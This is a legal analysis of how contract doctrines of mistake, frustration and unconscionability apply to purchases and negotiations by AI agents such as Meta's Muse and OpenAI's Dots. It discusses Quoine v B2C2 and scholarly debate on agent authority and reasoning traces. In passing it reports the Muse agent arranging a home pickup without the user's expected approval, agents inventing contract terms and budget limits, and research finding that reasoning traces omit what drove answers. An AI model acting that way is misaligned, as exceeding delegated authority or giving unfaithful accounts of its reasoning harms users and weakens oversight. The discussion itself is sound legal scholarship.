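# Mistake, frustration and unconscionability: what contract law's excuses imply for AI agents that make deals

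## How an AI agent binds its user, and how contract law lets people out

Contract law determines which agreements courts enforce and what a party who breaks one must pay. Regret alone does not excuse a party, so a buyer who agreed to pay too much normally still owes the money. Courts do accept a few excuses: the parties made the deal on a false belief, a later event wrecked it, or one side took unfair advantage of the other. Judges in England and the United States developed these excuses for bargains between people, who could come to court and say what they had known and meant.

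Software now makes some of those bargains. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a user, for example by ordering, paying or agreeing terms, without the user approving each step. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the deal. When such a deal turns out to be mistaken, impossible to perform or exploitative, a court has to apply the old excuses to a negotiation that may have involved no people.

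### What agents can buy at the end of 2026

Two consumer products illustrate what AI agents can now do for their users. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). By early November it had more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026), and it reached Britain on 24 November. OpenAI's Dots work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match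 policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

A person still has to approve each purchase at checkout. Meta requires a separate approval for each Muse purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI opened to some American subscribers in November. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises this check on every purchase as a safety feature. But the company expects to loosen it. Steele quotes its forecast that users will come to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits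 on spending, category or time that they set in advance. Some sellers resist shopping agents. Amazon moved almost at once to block Muse from shopping on its site, and United Airlines has restricted agents' access to its own.

On the day Muse reached Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) stated that UK consumer protection law applies to personal agents as it does to any other product. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), an earlier joint statement by the CMA and three other UK regulators, explains how existing legal frameworks cover these agents. Consumer protection law mostly governs how a business treats its customers. Ordinary contract law determines whether a user owes a seller money for something an agent agreed to.

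### How a deal forms when nobody reads it

A contract in England needs an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value from each side) and an intention to create legal relations. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that becomes a contract when the other side accepts it. English courts usually treat a price on a shelf or a website as an invitation to make offers, so the customer's order is the offer and the shop's confirmation is the acceptance. Two computers can exchange those messages in less than a second.

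Under the objective theory of contract, a court gives the parties' words and conduct the meaning a reasonable person in the other party's position would have given them, so private beliefs matter much less than most people expect. The classic English case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871). A racehorse trainer inspected a sample of oats and bought the lot, believing the oats were old. They were new, and he refused to take them. The judges held that his private belief about their age did not by itself release him. American courts take the same approach. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), the owner of a Virginia farm wrote out an agreement to sell it on the back of a restaurant bill and later said it was a joke. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken it seriously.

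The objective theory suits automated deals because it does not require anyone to show that a machine had a state of mind. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, conclude that it may accommodate offers and acceptances generated by an AI system, provided the system works within parameters set by people who intend to enter legal relations. The theory also protects users from some absurd deals. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how an American customer coaxed a car dealer's chatbot into accepting one dollar for a new car. A customer who engineered that answer can hardly claim he reasonably believed the dealer meant it.

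An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so it cannot itself owe anything under a contract. Holder and McDonald explain that courts instead attribute the contract to whoever deployed the system, which means treating what the system did as that person's act. Air Canada resisted attribution before a tribunal in British Columbia after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot had its own legal identity, so the company was not liable for what it told customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible. The claim was about misleading information, so the case did not decide how contracts form, but it shows that a tribunal is unlikely to accept "the software did it" as a defence. Statutes in many countries also recognise contracts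 that automated systems make.

### Authority and its limits

Suppose a café chain tells its agent to buy 500 kg of coffee "at a reasonable price". The market price is £8 a kilogram, so the order should cost about £4,000. If the agent pays £8.20 a kilogram, nobody will argue. But the agent might instead order 5,000 kg.

With a human buyer, a court in England or the United States would look for two kinds of authority. Actual authority is the permission that the principal (the person the agent acts for) has given the agent, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led the counterparty to believe. The leading English case on the difference is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A director of a property company acted as its managing director, though the board had never appointed him to that post, and hired a firm of architects. The Court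 of Appeal made the company pay their fees because the board had let him act in the role and the architects had relied on that.

The café chain's instruction gives the agent no actual authority to order 5,000 kg, but the supplier cannot see that instruction. If the order comes through the account the chain always uses, and the quantity is not so unusual that the supplier should question it, apparent authority will probably bind the chain to the deal. A supplier who knew of the 500 kg limit could not rely on apparent authority.

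In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Muse struck a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it, and the buyer left with nothing after about 20 minutes. According to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), Robb had switched on a standing permission for Marketplace replies but expected to give another approval before any visit. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), published while Meta was still investigating, noted that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority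 it already had.

That uncertainty concerns actual authority. The buyer's case looks stronger on apparent authority, because the messages came from the seller's own account and were about his listing, and the buyer couldn't see the settings behind them. Under English rules, which are similar to Ontario's, he could plausibly have argued that Robb had sold him a keyboard. No court had to decide, because the two men made amends. But the episode shows that approval at the checkout leaves much uncovered, because Muse was selling and reached agreement through chat messages.

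Agency law assumes that the agent is a person, which makes it awkward to speak of a program's authority. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, under which one person agrees that another "person" will act on his or her behalf and under his or her control. Gilbert + Tobin compare several ways legal writers have tried to get round this difficulty. The simplest is to treat the software as a tool, like a parking machine that displays the owner's terms. This works well for a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input, because the owner chose the rule that produced the price even without knowing the price. It works less well for the café chain, whose only rule was "reasonable". The legal scholar Lauren Scholz argues that such vague instructions do not show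 enough intention to support a promise, and would treat the software as a "constructive agent", which means courts would borrow the rules of agency without pretending that the program is a person.

Another scholar, Oliver, thinks that this is too complicated. Oliver argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has made an open offer to the world, on whatever terms the program proposes. Judges would then not need to work out what the program believed or intended. But because the offer has no limits, the café chain would owe for all 5,000 kg even to a supplier who had good reason to doubt the order. Constructive agency handles that case better because it keeps the limits on an agent's authority. For routine purchases, the chain has to pay under any of these theories.

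### Three ways the coffee order can go wrong

Suppose then that the deal does bind the chain. The excuses that remain differ by the time and the kind of the defect.

In case A, the supplier's system lists the coffee at £0.80 instead of £8, and the agent's order costs £400. This is a case of mistake, which means a false belief held when the contract is made. A mistake is common if both sides make the contract on the same false basic assumption. Here only the supplier is mistaken, so the mistake is unilateral, and relief usually depends on what the other side knew or should have known. The supplier wants to escape the contract, so the café chain's knowledge matters, but nobody at the chain has seen the price.

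In case B the price is right, but after the order the warehouse burns down with the coffee in it. The contract was for that identified lot, so the supplier cannot send other sacks instead. English lawyers call this frustration, which applies when a later event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. American courts also recognise a broader excuse, impracticability, which applies when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance extremely burdensome. If the fire had happened the night before the order and neither side had known about it, this would be a case of common mistake.

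In case C, the supplier's bot negotiates with the agent and gets £14 a kilogram, a two-year renewal and a clause ruling out refunds. The first delivery costs £7,000, which is £3,000 over the market price. The relevant doctrine is unconscionability, because the complaint is about how the supplier got the bargain, what it contains, or both. Mistake and frustration don't fit, because no one was wrong about a fact and nothing has been destroyed.

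A successful excuse can make a contract void, voidable or discharged. A void contract never had any legal effect, whatever the parties believed. A voidable contract is valid until the party with the complaint chooses to set it aside. A discharged contract was valid until the discharge, after which the parties need not perform their remaining obligations.

| Excuse | Coffee order | Usual effect in England | Usual effect in the United States |
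|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Case A | Void | Voidable by the party whom the mistake harms |
| Frustration or impracticability | Case B | Discharged automatically by the event | Remaining duties discharged |
| Unconscionability | Case C | Voidable | Court may refuse to enforce the contract or strike out the unfair term |

Rescission means setting a contract aside and putting the parties back where they started. In England a party can lose the right to rescind by confirming the deal after learning the facts or by waiting too long. The right can also be lost if an innocent third party has since bought the goods or if nobody can restore the original position. Restitution means giving back money or benefits received under a deal that failed. It is narrower than damages for breach. If the café chain paid £4,000 in advance for coffee that burned, restitution concerns the £4,000 and not the profit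 the chain would have made from the coffee.

These labels matter more when an agent made the deal, because someone has to notice that a contract is voidable and then act. A café owner who never read the terms in case C may first learn of the renewal clause when the second year's invoice arrives. By then, customers have drunk the coffee and the owner can't return it.

### The decision before the deal

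A judge who hears case A will have months to consider the supplier's price history, the messages and the opinions of people in the coffee trade. The agent has a listing at a tenth of the market price and an instruction to pay something reasonable. On one reading, £0.80 easily satisfies that instruction. The price might reflect a clearance sale, stale stock or a misplaced decimal point, and the agent can place the order, query the price with the supplier or hand the decision to a person at the chain. In case C it could also decline the deal. In case B the agent had nothing to detect when it ordered, but it chose whether to pay in advance and whether to accept a contract tied to one particular lot.

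Courts use these doctrines to decide what to do with a finished deal. The doctrines give very little guidance on when a buyer should have stopped to ask, since human buyers used common sense to decide that and mostly bore the loss when they got it wrong. Kolt raises the same problem with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Does the instruction carry unstated limits, and when and how often must the agent come back for consent? Muse and Dots currently ask for approval at every checkout. Once users can approve purchases in advance, as OpenAI expects, the agent will have to decide which orders to query before it pays.

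## Mistaken deals: what courts have decided when software was trading

The supplier in case A listed its coffee at £0.80 a kilogram when it meant £8. English and American courts have long released sellers from deals like that, but they usually ask first what the buyer knew when the order was placed. Nobody at the café chain knew anything about the order at that point, because an AI agent placed it. A Singapore court faced a much larger version of this problem in 2020, and its answer suits older trading software better than it suits AI agents.

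### The tests for human buyers

English courts take their test for common mistake from *Great Peace Shipping v Tsavliris Salvage* (2002). A salvage company had hired a ship, the Great Peace, for at least five days to stand by a damaged vessel in the southern Indian Ocean. Both sides thought the ships were about 35 miles apart, but they were about 410 miles apart. When the company found a closer ship, it cancelled and refused to pay. To avoid paying, it had to show that both sides had assumed something false, that neither had guaranteed it was true or was to blame for the error, and that the error made the contract impossible to perform. The Great Peace could still have arrived in time for several days' useful work, so the Court of Appeal made the company pay the five days' hire.

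Very few parties can meet that test. American law is more generous, at least as written. Under section 152 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can avoid a contract over a shared mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially upset the exchange to that party's disadvantage. Performance need not be impossible, but the party must not have borne the risk of the mistake.

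Unilateral mistake is the more useful doctrine for wrong prices. In the English case *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), sellers of Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. He tried to hold the sellers to their offer and lost. The earlier negotiations had all been per piece, as was customary in the trade, so he could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant what they wrote.

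In England the mistake must also concern a term of the contract, such as the price. A mistake about the surrounding facts is not enough, even if the other side notices it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee settled a claim over a delayed ship for too little after getting the date of unloading wrong. The other company's employee spotted the error and kept quiet, but the settlement still bound both companies.

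American courts can excuse a seller's mistake even when the buyer didn't know about it. Under section 153 of the Restatement, a mistaken party can avoid the contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper's typesetting error advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer didn't know the price was wrong, but California's highest court still let the dealer avoid the contract.

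Under Section 154, neither kind of relief is available to a party who bears the risk of the mistake. A party bears that risk if the contract assigns it to them, if a court finds it reasonable to do so, or if they knew when making the contract that they had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts and went ahead anyway. Lawyers call this last situation conscious ignorance.

The Singapore case of *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005) shows how these rules work when a website sells to people. The website mistakenly listed a laser printer that normally cost S$3,854 for S$66. Six friends found the listing in the middle of the night and ordered 1,606 printers, and the website confirmed the orders automatically. At the normal price, the printers would have cost them about S$6 million more. The buyers said they had believed the price was genuine, but they had been messaging each other about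 it for hours, and some had looked up the printer's usual price. The courts found that each of them knew about the error and held the contracts void.

None of the six had admitted this. The judges inferred it from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person in the buyers' position would have realised. They also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, which lawyers call Nelsonian knowledge after the admiral who put his telescope to his blind eye. All of this assumes a buyer who can notice something and choose to ignore it.

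### Thirteen trades around midnight

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, software traded for both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market-maker, a firm that keeps posting offers to buy and sell so that other customers always have someone to trade with. By its own estimate, it did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. A program called the Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and generated Quoine's orders from them. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The price feed failed, the Quoter stopped posting new orders to swap Ether for Bitcoin, and no alert went out because alerts were turned off.

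Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders. Two of these customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange constantly recalculated what it would cost them to buy the Ether back from the available orders. With hardly any orders left, that cost rose sharply, and on the night of 19 April the system flagged that the two traders might not be able to repay. As programmed, it began buying Ether for them at the best price on offer, without contacting either of them.

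The best price on offer came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had also given it a fallback price for selling Ether in case those orders ran out. He first set this very high, then cut it to 50 Bitcoin per Ether and finally to 10. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Pulsar, the buyer in most of these trades, owned about 13.5 Bitcoin. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal counted 13 trades, though some later accounts give the number as seven and the dissenting judge mentions seven B2C2 orders.

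At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the Bitcoin back from B2C2's account. But under Quoine's own terms a filled order was irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine could not change its customers' contracts by posting a new document without telling them. Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades were void or voidable for mistake. Quoine was not a party to the trades, but the judges assumed for the sake of argument that it could rely on the traders' mistake.

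### Why the trades stood

Four of the five judges rejected the mistake defence. The exchange's software had orders to buy at the best available price, B2C2's had an order to sell at 10, and both programs did what their programmers intended. In their view, the two traders' error was to assume that the exchange would work properly, or that some safeguard would stop trading if it didn't. That assumption was about the platform and was not a term of the trades, so the traders were in the same position as the employee with the wrong date in *Statoil*. The judges rejected common mistake more quickly, because B2C2 had made no mistake about its price.

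The Singapore Court of Appeal went on to consider equity, the body of rules that judges developed to soften harsh results, because Singapore also allows relief for unilateral mistake there. The balance of English authority is against such relief. A contract is voidable in equity if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known of the mistake, and the court left open whether a mistaken assumption could be enough. It therefore had to decide whose knowledge to examine when software had made the trades while nobody was awake.

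The courts looked at the programmer's state of mind, because B2C2's software was deterministic and every price it offered resulted from what Boonen, its programmer, had written. A court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. It considers the whole period from the programming until the contract is made, so the test also covers someone who learns of an error later and leaves the software running to profit from it.

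Boonen passed the test. The trial judge had accepted that he set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual market conditions. He knew that someone might accept the price one day but thought this unlikely, and he had never considered traders who borrow. He learned of the failed price feed only after the trades. His email did not count because it showed what he thought the next morning, after the trades had been made.

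Quoine had suggested that the court instead imagine the traders meeting face to face on an exchange floor just before the deal. The majority called this wholly artificial. The parties had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a last look at the price, and the judges did not think a court should add one afterwards.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, sat on the case as an international judge (hence "Mance IJ"). He agreed with the rest of the Singapore Court of Appeal that the mistake did not concern a term, so the trades were not void, but he would have held them voidable in equity. He wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," and asked what any honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He found the answer in an early-morning email from B2C2.

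His main objection to the majority's programmer test is a good one. A court normally judges a human seller's knowledge by the state of the market on the day of the sale, but this test required Quoine to show that Boonen had known, months earlier, that every possible sale at 10 Bitcoin would be someone's error. Almost no programmer could know that, because some freak event could usually explain such a price. No such event occurred on 19 April, and Boonen, whose firm was connected to 15 exchanges, could see that.

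Mance IJ also considered that B2C2's software might have resold the Bitcoin to an innocent buyer before anyone noticed the trades. Treating the trades as voidable rather than void would protect that buyer. The software had in fact sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody argued that this should prevent relief. Quoine's carelessness did not trouble him much. The same thing could have happened if a mouse had chewed through the cable to the price feed, and he thought the law needed an answer for that case too.

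Suppose a reseller had programmed a bot to buy any electronics listed at less than half their resale value, and it had found the S$66 printers in *Digilandmall* while he was asleep. He had clearance sales in mind when he programmed it. He did not know that only a mistaken seller would accept such orders, because plenty of shops discount old stock. Six human buyers had to give up their 1,606 printers, but under the majority's test he would probably keep them because he did not see the price when the bot ordered, while under Mance IJ's test he would lose them.

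The majority's argument is stronger for trades on an exchange than for sales in a shop. Traders who buy from B2C2 need to know that its own purchases will stand, and it is hard to distinguish a terrible price from an impossible one when markets can move sharply overnight. A shop selling printers has much less need for that certainty, and it can usually refund the money before anything leaves the warehouse.

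*Quoine* is a single decision from one country's highest court, and the judges disagreed on the point that matters most here. The outcome depended heavily on the trial judge's view that Boonen was honest. The parties were professional traders whose contract called filled orders irreversible, so the case is a weak guide to disputes involving a consumer or a small café. It is persuasive authority in England and Australia, and perhaps in the United States, but it doesn't bind courts in any of them. The other cases aren't a representative sample, because a shop that spots a pricing mistake usually cancels the order and few customers sue. The disputes that reach judgment tend to involve a lot of money or very stubborn people. The cases do establish that judges can apply the existing law of mistake to automated trades without a new statute.

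### When the software can notice the error

Both opinions in *Quoine* concern software that could not have noticed anything. The trial judge said the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own, and the Singapore Court of Appeal stated its rule for deterministic programs. The contracts scholar Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, calls *Quoine* a relatively easy case because the software was deterministic, so a court could check the programmer's account against the code.

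The café chain's agent has no obvious programmer. An AI company trained the model, another firm may have built the purchasing tool around it, and someone at the chain typed "at a reasonable price". None of them decided to accept £0.80. Their intentions may also be a poor guide to what the agent does. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay had pairs of AI agents negotiate software licences. The agents produced contract terms that were in nobody's instructions and made up budget limits.

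Suppose the agent looks up past prices and, before ordering, writes, "Probably a decimal error. Order before they fix it." The printer buyers said much the same to each other. If a purchasing clerk had written the note, the chain's contract would be at serious risk, because agency law generally treats what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer. But nobody at the chain has seen the agent's note. The *Quoine* majority counted what the programmer or "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract, and here neither learned of the error. If a court applied those words literally, the chain would get its cheap coffee because the agent, rather than an employee, noticed the error.

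That would be a bad rule, and the Singapore Court of Appeal was already worried about something like it. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had warned that users of contracting software might become immune from the doctrine of mistake, because they never know about a deal until it is done. The majority replied that the doctrine can still apply if the programmer foresaw the type of mistake and set out to exploit it. That test covers a program written to hunt for pricing errors, but not a general-purpose agent that comes across one by itself.

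A court could close the gap by treating the agent's findings as the chain's knowledge, as it would with a clerk, but it would then have to decide whether a program's output amounts to knowledge. Mance IJ's approach seems to fit AI agents better because it avoids that question. The judge asks what a reasonable coffee buyer would have thought of the price, given the information available to the buyer's side. The weakness is hindsight, since an error looks more obvious after someone has pointed it out. The doctrine of wilful blindness could also apply to a chain that deliberately set up its agent never to report suspicious bargains. Legislatures could also adopt article 8 of the model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, which deals with unexpected actions by automated systems.

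### Looking beyond the programmer

Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, thinks the Singapore courts reached the right result but considered what too few people knew. Programmers write code to a client's instructions, much as lawyers draft contracts, and nobody would work out what a client intended by asking only the lawyer. The problem is worse with off-the-shelf software, because its author may never hear of the deal. Dhanoa would also ask what the contracting party knew and why it chose that program over another.

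In *Quoine* this made no difference because Boonen was both programmer and director, but it would matter a great deal for the café chain. If the chain had picked an agent because its maker advertised its ability to find pricing errors, a court should consider that. But most users will choose a shopping agent for ordinary reasons, and a court following Dhanoa's wider inquiry would then only find another person who knew nothing about the price.

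Giancaspro (2022), in *I, Contract*, considers the opposite case, in which a user regrets what his own software did. A smart coffee machine is instructed to order only as much coffee as necessary. It predicts a stressful holiday season and buys double. Giancaspro calls this a decision rather than a mistake, because the machine stayed within its instructions and its owner knew that it could make choices. It would be different if a coding fault had taken the machine outside its instructions. Common mistake does not help the owner either, because *Great Peace* requires that the contract be impossible to perform, and this one can still be performed. Owners who delegate such choices have gambled on liking the results, and Giancaspro concludes that mistake will rarely excuse them.

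Much of the earlier writing dealt with programming errors, and Giancaspro puts Vincent Ooi's *Contracts Formed by Software* (2022), which approaches these contracts through the law of mistake, in that group. An error is fairly easy to tell from a decision when a program has a bug, but harder with an AI agent. The café's agent might read the price of a 250-gram bag as the price of a kilogram and order on that basis. Nothing in the code has malfunctioned, and the agent was free to choose a supplier, so on Giancaspro's definition this looks like a decision. Yet it rests on an error of fact that would count as a mistake if a clerk had made it. The café would probably still lose in England under the ordinary rule in *Hartog*, because a clerk's misreading doesn't release the employer either unless the seller knew about it. The agent's freedom to choose has little to do with that result.

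### Does using a fallible agent mean accepting its errors?

Everyone who uses an AI agent knows that agents make mistakes, so an American court might conclude that the user has accepted the risk under section 154 of the Restatement and cannot rely on mistake.

Dhanoa comes close to this view. The trial judge in *Quoine* had listed safeguards that the exchange lacked: an alert for a failed price feed, a circuit breaker (an automatic halt to trading) for an empty order book or an abnormal price, price limits on forced sales, and a check that customers owned what the system was selling. Dhanoa argues that Quoine consciously ignored the limits of its knowledge by leaving all of these out. In Dhanoa's view, courts could expect the precautions that are normal in the trade, but should not demand a safeguard against every conceivable accident.

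This is sensible policy, but it stretches the text. Conscious ignorance requires a party to be aware that it lacks knowledge of the facts it is mistaken about. Quoine had no idea that its price feed was down. It had been careless, but section 157 of the Restatement provides that carelessness in failing to discover the facts does not normally bar relief. Conscious ignorance fits the two traders even less well, since they had designed nothing. Dhanoa's point fits better under the last part of section 154, which lets a court put the risk on a party when that is reasonable in the circumstances.

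The same objection applies to users of AI agents. A user can know that agents sometimes misread prices without knowing that this agent may have misread this price. If general awareness were enough to put the risk of a mistake on the user, any business that employed a human clerk would bear the risk of every typing error, and *Donovan* would have been decided the other way. The car dealer surely knew that newspapers print typos, and it had not checked the proof, but the court did not make it bear the risk.

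Some users of agents may bear the risk of a mistake under section 154. A user who clicks through a warning that the agent could not verify a price has treated limited knowledge as sufficient, as that section describes. Arguably, so has a firm that switches off price checks to save time. Gervais and Nay would put more of the risk on users generally, arguing that people who delegate discretion bear the risk of how it is exercised, and that users are often better placed than counterparties to understand the systems they deploy. That is a strong reason to hold the chain to an order that its agent had authority to place, but a weaker reason to refuse relief when the supplier had noticed the agent's error and said nothing, because the supplier could have prevented the loss with one message.

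### Can a reasoning trace show what a party knew?

AI agents often leave a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Such a trace looks like the evidence that a court deciding *Quoine* would have wanted, but scholars disagreed in 2026 about whether it has any value as evidence.

Gervais and Nay apply the objective theory strictly. They argue that contract law has never been concerned with inner mental states, and that the decision to deploy an agent supplies whatever intention the law needs. On this view, a trace adds little, at least to the question of whether a contract exists. Hoffman answers that they are right only some of the time. Even in *Lucy v Zehmer*, the case of the farm sold on a restaurant bill, the buyer had to believe that the seller was serious. Hoffman also lists mistake among the doctrines that may depend on what a party knew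 when the contract was made.

James Toomey, a contracts scholar at Iowa, goes further in the other direction. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes his example, in which two language models agree to trade 1,000 widgets for $1,000. A bystander would see a deal, but Toomey thinks it would be absurd to enforce it, because neither model means anything by its words and no person has agreed to anything. He reads the objective theory as a rule of evidence that helps courts find out what people agreed to without trusting their later accounts. If he is right, an agent has no beliefs for a trace to reveal, though the trace might still help show what people had set the agent up to do.

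Hoffman likes the theory but thinks the example is too easy. Real agents act for firms, and suppliers rely on those agents when they ship widgets. American statutes already treat contracts between electronic agents as binding even if nobody reviewed the terms. The hard cases concern people who authorised the agent but not the particular deal, and who may have deliberately avoided knowing about it.

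Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A provenance record shows what instructions the agent had, which tools it used and what it agreed to, with times and signatures. Companies have made good progress towards producing reliable ones. A fidelity record would show why the agent acted as it did, and Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models. He cites 2025 Anthropic research on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers planted hints that changed the model's answers, and its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but Hoffman warns that training can also lead models to leave reasoning out of the visible text. Asking the agent afterwards is no use, because it composes a new explanation each time.

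These doubts are more serious for some legal questions than for others. If two firms disagree about what an ambiguous clause means, a court wants to know why the agent actually accepted it, and an unreliable trace could mislead. Mistake usually raises the simpler question of whether the buyer's side had good grounds to think the price was wrong. A note reading "probably a decimal error", time-stamped before the order, is useful evidence even if something else caused the agent to buy, because it shows that the buyer's own system had produced a warning. A trace with no such warning proves much less, since the model may have detected the odd price without writing it down. The provenance record may be the best evidence. If it shows that the agent had loaded a year of prices at around £8, a judge can work out what a reasonable buyer would have concluded without needing a theory of how the model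 thinks.

Firms may agree to keep this material out of court. Hoffman drafts a sample clause that bars both sides from bringing a claim based on an account of why an agent accepted a term. The clause makes exceptions for fraud, disputes about the agent's authority, and defects such as unconscionability that the law does not let parties waive. Mistake is not one of the exceptions, and parties are generally free to decide who bears the risk of a mistake. A supplier that agreed to such a clause might therefore be unable to use the agent's note about the decimal point.

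### The £0.80 coffee

In case A the supplier's prospects depend first on how the wrong price arose. If an employee typed £0.80 instead of £8, the supplier made a mistake about a term, as the sellers did in *Hartog* and *Digilandmall*. If a pricing program produced £0.80 because it had lost its data feed, and otherwise ran as designed, the café chain can cite the *Quoine* majority to argue that the supplier was only wrong about how its own system would behave. It seems odd that so much should depend on this difference, since the two listings look identical to the buyer.

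If the price was a typing error, the supplier in England must show that the chain knew about it, or at least could not reasonably have taken the offer at face value. A price at a tenth of the market rate is suspicious but not conclusive. The printers in *Digilandmall* were on sale for less than 2% of their usual price. The hare skins in *Hartog* were at about a third, but the buyer there had been negotiating per piece. If the listing said "fresh stock", so that stale coffee couldn't explain the low price, and the agent had the supplier's £8 invoices from last month, the supplier has a decent case under Mance IJ's approach but a poor one if the court looks only for a person who knew. The agent's note about a decimal error would help a lot if the court treated it as the chain's knowledge.

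An American court could set the contract aside more easily, because under section 153 it is enough that the chain had reason to know of the mistake. The section's other ground, that enforcement would be unconscionable, looks weaker for a loss of £3,600 on a single order, but it would be stronger if hundreds of agents had found the same listing overnight.

Someone at the supplier will probably notice before the van leaves, cancel the order and refund the £400. To recover the £3,600 it would have saved, the café chain would then have to sue and explain to a judge why it believed 80p a kilogram was a genuine price for fresh coffee.

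## Deals overtaken by events: frustration, impracticability and hardship

In case B, a warehouse fire destroyed the coffee that the café chain's agent had ordered. English law once gave little relief to parties hit by such events. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a tenant still owed rent after an army drove him off the land, because his promise to pay made no exception for war. Courts have softened this rule since the 1860s, but only to a limited extent.

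### The burnt hall and the cancelled coronation

The change began with *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). A promoter had hired a music hall for four days of concerts, but it burned down before the first one. Nobody was to blame, and the contract did not mention fire. The judges held that both sides had assumed the hall would still exist, so they read that condition into the contract and released both sides. The promoter did not have to pay for the hall, but he could not recover what he had already spent on advertising.

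In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of a flat in Pall Mall on the two days planned for Edward VII's coronation processions. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. Henry could still have used the flat, but the Court of Appeal excused him from paying the balance. English lawyers call this frustration of purpose.

Hutton had hired a steamboat that same week to take paying passengers to the king's naval review. The review was cancelled too, but the Court of Appeal still held him to the hire. In *Canary Wharf v EMA* (2019), the High Court judge Marcus Smith explained that Krell and Henry were both dealing in a view of the procession, whereas Hutton's excursion was his own business venture, in which the boat's owners had no stake. Smith's reasoning suggests that it is useful to ask whether a lower price would have cured the complaint. It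 would have satisfied Hutton, but Henry's flat was pointless at almost any price without the procession outside.

Suppose the café chain's agent books hotel rooms at triple the usual rate because a coffee trade fair is coming to town, and the organisers then cancel the fair. The chain still has to pay, because the hotel sold rooms at the market rate. Even if the hotel knew why the chain wanted the rooms, that would not make the fair part of the bargain.

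### Harder is not different

Most contracts that go wrong can still be performed, but at a higher cost. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months and took 22, mainly because it could not find enough skilled workers. It argued that the delay had ended the contract, which would have let it claim more than the agreed price. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the builder had still built the houses it agreed to build, though slowly and at a loss. Under Lord Radcliffe's test, which English courts still use, a contract is frustrated if events make performance "radically different" from what the parties undertook, without either being at fault.

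*Canary Wharf v EMA* tested the limits of that rule with much more money at stake. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had a 25-year lease on its London headquarters, and after the Brexit vote an EU regulation required it to move to Amsterdam. The lease had no break clause, so unless the agency found another tenant, it faced about £500 million in rent over the next 20 years, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2019). The agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease.

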